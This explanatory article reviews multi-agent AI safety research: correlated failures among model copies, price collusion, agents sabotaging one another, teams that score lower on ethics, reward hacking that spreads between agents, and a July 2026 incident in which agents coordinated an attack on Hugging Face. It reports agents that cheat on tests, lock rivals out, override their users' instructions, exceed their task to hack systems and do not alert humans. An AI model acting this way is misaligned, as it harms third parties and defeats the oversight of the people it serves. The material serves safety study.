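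The average is one failure a week either way. A single-agent test measures the 0.1% chance that any given instance fails, so it can't show which of these risks the company faces. Suppose model A fails at random in one run out of 1,000, whatever the situation, while model B always fails in one situation out of 1,000 and never in the rest. A developer who tries one instance in each of 10,000 situations will see about ten failures from either model. To tell them apart, the developer has to run several instances in the same situation. Ten instances of B will all pass or all fail, while ten instances of A will almost never fail together.

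Correlation reduces risk when one failure is enough to cause a disaster, such as leaking a secret. Perfect correlation then cuts the weekly risk from 63% to 0.1%. But correlation does harm when the company relies on most of its agents being sound. If one agent approves fraudulent refunds, the losses are small and another agent may notice, but if all 1,000 start approving them in the same week, the losses are much larger and no agent is left to report the fraud.

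Engineers encountered this problem long before language models existed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson's test of programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Copies of a model have even more in common than those programmers did.

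### How alike copies behave

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) described several cases of copies making the same choice. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma all settled on one strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which lowered everyone's score. Other agents shared a job queue with limited capacity and could not coordinate. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

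An agent can call a branch almost anything, so 18 matches out of 30 suggest that copies will also make the same choice when it matters more, although a shared branch name is not itself a failure of alignment. The conditions favoured matches because the agents ran on one model and started together. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, since they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models.

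As with panels of AI judges, mixing models from several developers may not help much. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated financial markets and found that the errors of two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than those of two weaker models from the same company. It is unclear whether this holds outside markets.

Similar agents can also collude easily. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell goods with the same wholesale cost, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

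### Copies with incompatible instructions

Copies don't cooperate automatically, however. In another Anthropic experiment, three instances of one model each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. Each had its own virtual machine, the program ran on a fourth, and at first no instance knew the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

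Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them. Agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Anthropic sorted the episodes by outcome: one agent won by locking the others out, all but one gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or nothing was settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out or with nothing settled.

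The 98% figure describes how the episodes ended, and some of the Mythos truces came only after one agent had locked the others out. In many successful episodes, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in, which is probably what their users would have wanted. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead held a contest to see which language ran fastest. The Rust agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions, so the agents settled a dispute between their users without consulting them.

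It is unclear how much of the sabotage depended on having several agents. One way to test this would be to run a single agent while an ordinary automatic script keeps removing its work. If the agent still disguised its code and locked accounts, the problem would be how the model handles obstacles, not how it handles other agents.

### Teams that lose sight of the whole task

The agents in the conflict over languages had incompatible orders. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead studied teams whose members all had the same goal. They compared single agents with teams of the same model on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one.

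In ten of the tasks, a simulated consultancy had to write a business proposal. Each task was based on a real case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company. The consultancy's members had roles, such as research director or cost analyst, and emailed each other. In the other two tasks, a software team had to build a news recommender that attracts views without spreading misinformation, and a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget. A language model scored the proposals' ethics against a rubric adapted from Claude's constitution, while Shen and colleagues measured what the finished programs did. All scores ran from 0 to 1.

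With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on business and worse on ethics, on average, than single agents. In one example from Shen and colleagues, a bank wanted higher profits from consumer loans. A single agent declined to target the most profitable customers, which it called predatory lending, and instead proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. It scored 1.0 on ethics and 0.1 on business. A team proposed finding customers in low-income areas, offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing offers, and limiting attention from regulators. The teams scored 0.35 on ethics and 0.8 on business.

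Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. But when Shen and colleagues left out all refusals, the difference fell only from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale. They also had crowdworkers rate 74 proposals without knowing which came from teams. The average ethics rating was 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for teams. The crowdworkers were not experts in ethics, but their ratings make it unlikely that the gap was just a quirk of the AI grader.

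The transcripts suggest two causes. First, when a manager divided the work, agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, tended to ignore ethics, while a single agent always saw the whole problem. Second, when some agents raised concerns, others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation even though it had written a more balanced version.

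Some teams were at least as ethical as a single agent. Shen and colleagues repeated the tests with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had evaluated specifically for safety as an agent. The table shows how much lower teams scored on ethics than single agents.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (ten tasks) | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommender | 0.142 | 0.142 |

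On the news task, single agents and teams both improved by about 0.21, so the gap between them stayed the same. Two OpenAI models showed no clear gap, but this isn't reassuring because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even alone, and GPT-5-mini's teams often failed to send correctly formatted emails. The gap varied little across 90 team arrangements that differed in size, structure and roles.

*Aligning AI Teams*, a follow-up with newer models, found no steady trend, so better models may not solve the problem as Opus 4.5's results might suggest. It returned to the sepsis task with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, so an average budget of $1,000 per patient covers treatment for at most 14 patients out of 100. But 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and missing a case is fatal,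 so each system had to choose between staying within budget and saving lives.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and about 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. A developer therefore can't predict how a model's teams will behave from the model's general ability or from its teams' results on a different task.

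*Aligning AI Teams* attributes much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to check the finished system for safety. When they did find a harmful result, they were more likely to ignore it or explain it away. This is partly a side effect of good behaviour, since developers train agents to stay within their assigned work.

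Adding reviewers or a group chat didn't reliably help. The best remedy combined two changes: one agent was put in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change any part of it, and the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing the work. Together, these changes brought the teams' safety back within the range of single agents. That range included a single agent with extra safety instructions, so the fair target was somewhat stricter than default behaviour.

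### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also learn bad behaviour from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish honestly.

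Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that could see each other's earlier submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated anyway. A rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't say whether a cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when it marked the cheat as accepted. Anthropic suggests that a central forum could help similar agents agree on good practices, but Vaid's results show that a shared record can also spread bad ones.

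Vaid also placed a single cheat in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so cheating doesn't always spread from one example.

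Seeing one accepted cheat affected the models very differently. It raised the cheating rate from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the task.

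Agents can also conform in their opinions. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) studied 50 copies of a model, which took turns stating an opinion after seeing everyone else's. Some groups leaned towards one side when they started evenly split. But when about 90% of the copies in such a group started on the other side, almost every run ended there, so the majority's view had overridden the model's own leaning.

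### The July 2026 incident

The largest known case of AI agents cooperating against instructions was accidental. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a specified flaw in a program. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, but many found a way to exchange messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the records on behalf of the evaluator METR and the research organisation Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

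Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but wrongly believed that the scoring system would read their records and disqualify them. Hundreds of agents shared this belief, and nobody on the board corrected it. Most of those who joined the attack seem to have wanted information about the scoring system so they could fool it.

About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before the first major breakthrough, and over 90% were afterwards. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One decided to continue, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". Another refused to take part. A third vetoed a plan to email a real person for access to data, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. Wijk and colleagues found only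 three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

Some agents also risked failing their own tasks by running experiments because the results would help the others. This was unselfish, but it served a goal that nobody had authorised.

Wijk and colleagues had to use AI to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts, and they warn that it made mistakes. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents involved. The rest ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. They saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them, but they couldn't rule it out.

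In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that agents' failures can be correlated. The OpenAI agents became dangerous in a particular situation, and many did so together, whereas much work on AI risk imagines a model that pursues a hidden goal everywhere. Anderson says this can happen when agents persuade one another or when something in their shared environment, such as a company's code, affects each of them separately. He therefore recommends monitoring agents with models from a different family.

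He also argues that groups of misbehaving agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than single ones, because an agent with a bigger goal has more reason to recruit help. He calls the evidence mixed. These agents did seek each other out after getting stuck, but their goal was still only to pass a test.

### Were these agents aligned to begin with?

The main objection to using these cases as evidence is that nobody had shown that the agents were aligned individually. If a model already cheats on its own, a thousand copies cheating together don't show that alignment breaks down in groups. They may only make the individual fault easier to see.

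For the July incident, the objection is largely right. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* found that cheating had become more common while these models were being trained, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. Training had also rewarded agents for getting around the limits of their environment. Of the tasks discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that no model had ever solved. Anderson adds that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The 1,200 agents were therefore not a fair sample of the tens of thousands that OpenAI ran. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

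The group still made things worse. OpenAI lists messages between agents as one of the causes, alongside impossible tasks and the models' persistence. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents together achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even over a long run. The incident is good evidence that a group can amplify misbehaviour, but it shows little about how well-behaved agents act together. It also shows little about released products, since OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual software and instructions can reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold.

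The objection is weaker against Shen and colleagues, because the single agents behaved well on many of the tasks where the teams didn't. Nobody showed that Opus 4.1 was aligned in general, but on the loan task it scored perfectly alone and poorly in a team, so a developer who tested it alone would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Vaid's experiments fall in between, because some of the effect appeared without any teammates. Telling lone agents that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests led 30 out of 68 to cheat, even though their instructions still prohibited it. When agents saw an accepted cheat presented as their own earlier work, 72 out of 84 copied it, compared with all 84 when it was presented as a teammate's. The presence of a teammate seems to matter less than learning that cheating works and that the system allows it.

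A model that behaves well in every situation its developer thought of may still fail in situations that its own copies create. Such failures could be counted as individual ones, since a developer could in principle test a lone agent on every message it might receive from others. But the developer would have to guess what a group will write, and few people would have guessed what appeared on OpenAI's message board. Running a group produces those messages without the developer having to guess them.

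### What a controlled test would need

To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to start with a model that reliably behaves well alone on the chosen task, then change one thing at a time. All the comparisons below would use the same tools and total computing budget, and all but the last would use the same model.

| Condition | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| One agent does the whole task | Whether the model behaves well alone |
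| One agent also reads messages saved from a team, with no mention of other agents | The effect of the information itself |
| Several copies each do the whole task without contact | Whether copies fail in the same situations |
| Several copies each do the whole task and exchange messages | The effect of contact |
| Several copies divide the task | The effect of splitting responsibility |
| Different models, each as reliable alone, divide the task | Whether sharing weights makes failures worse |

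Vaid gave single agents some of the same information as teams, and compared cheats that differed only in their label. *Aligning AI Teams* compared divided work with a single agent, and gave one version of that agent extra safety instructions to check whether the reminder alone could explain an improvement. Neither compared teams of copies with equally reliable teams of different models, so they don't show how much shared weights contribute to the problems. Such a comparison would also need to check the different models for shared errors, because the number of providers can overstate how different the models are, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns.

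Detecting rare failures would require many runs. A researcher who sees no failures in about 3,000 independent runs can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Running 3,000 copies once each in the same situation doesn't count as 3,000 independent runs. Under the formula used for panels of judges, 1,000 copies whose failures have a correlation of 0.1 provide about as much information as ten independent copies. For failures of a whole team, each team run counts as one run, however many agents are on the team.

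### Do newer models cooperate better?

On several measures, models stay aligned when they work in groups or as copies. Anthropic had up to 80 agents build a game together, submitting changes for others to merge into a shared program. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 submitted hundreds of changes but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly by avoiding each other's files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes while also sharing files extensively.

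In another test, four agents had to choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts known to all four pointed to the wrong choice, but each agent also had private facts that together pointed to the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running on other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so even the best groups lost some of the information their members had.

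Newer models were also better at noticing when one of four sources was lying. Anthropic warns against making agents more suspicious in general to catch more lies, because in the group-choice test they need to trust a lone colleague who has new information. Agents mostly don't yet have the courts, reputations and peer review that help people decide whom to trust.

The improvement in cooperation has exceptions, such as Mythos Preview, which had the largest safety gap on the sepsis task. Agents can also cooperate well for bad ends, as in the delegation games. The agents that attacked Hugging Face divided up the work and passed on their notes before their time ran out.

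Training for teamwork could therefore create new problems. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training agents to work under a coordinating agent was an important reason they deferred to others during the incident. He thinks competitive training has the opposite risk, because an agent that learns to resist manipulation by rivals may also become harder for people to correct. A developer would want an agent to accept help from other agents and correction from an overseer, but refuse other agents' requests to cheat. On the message board, requests from other agents looked much like ordinary work assignments.
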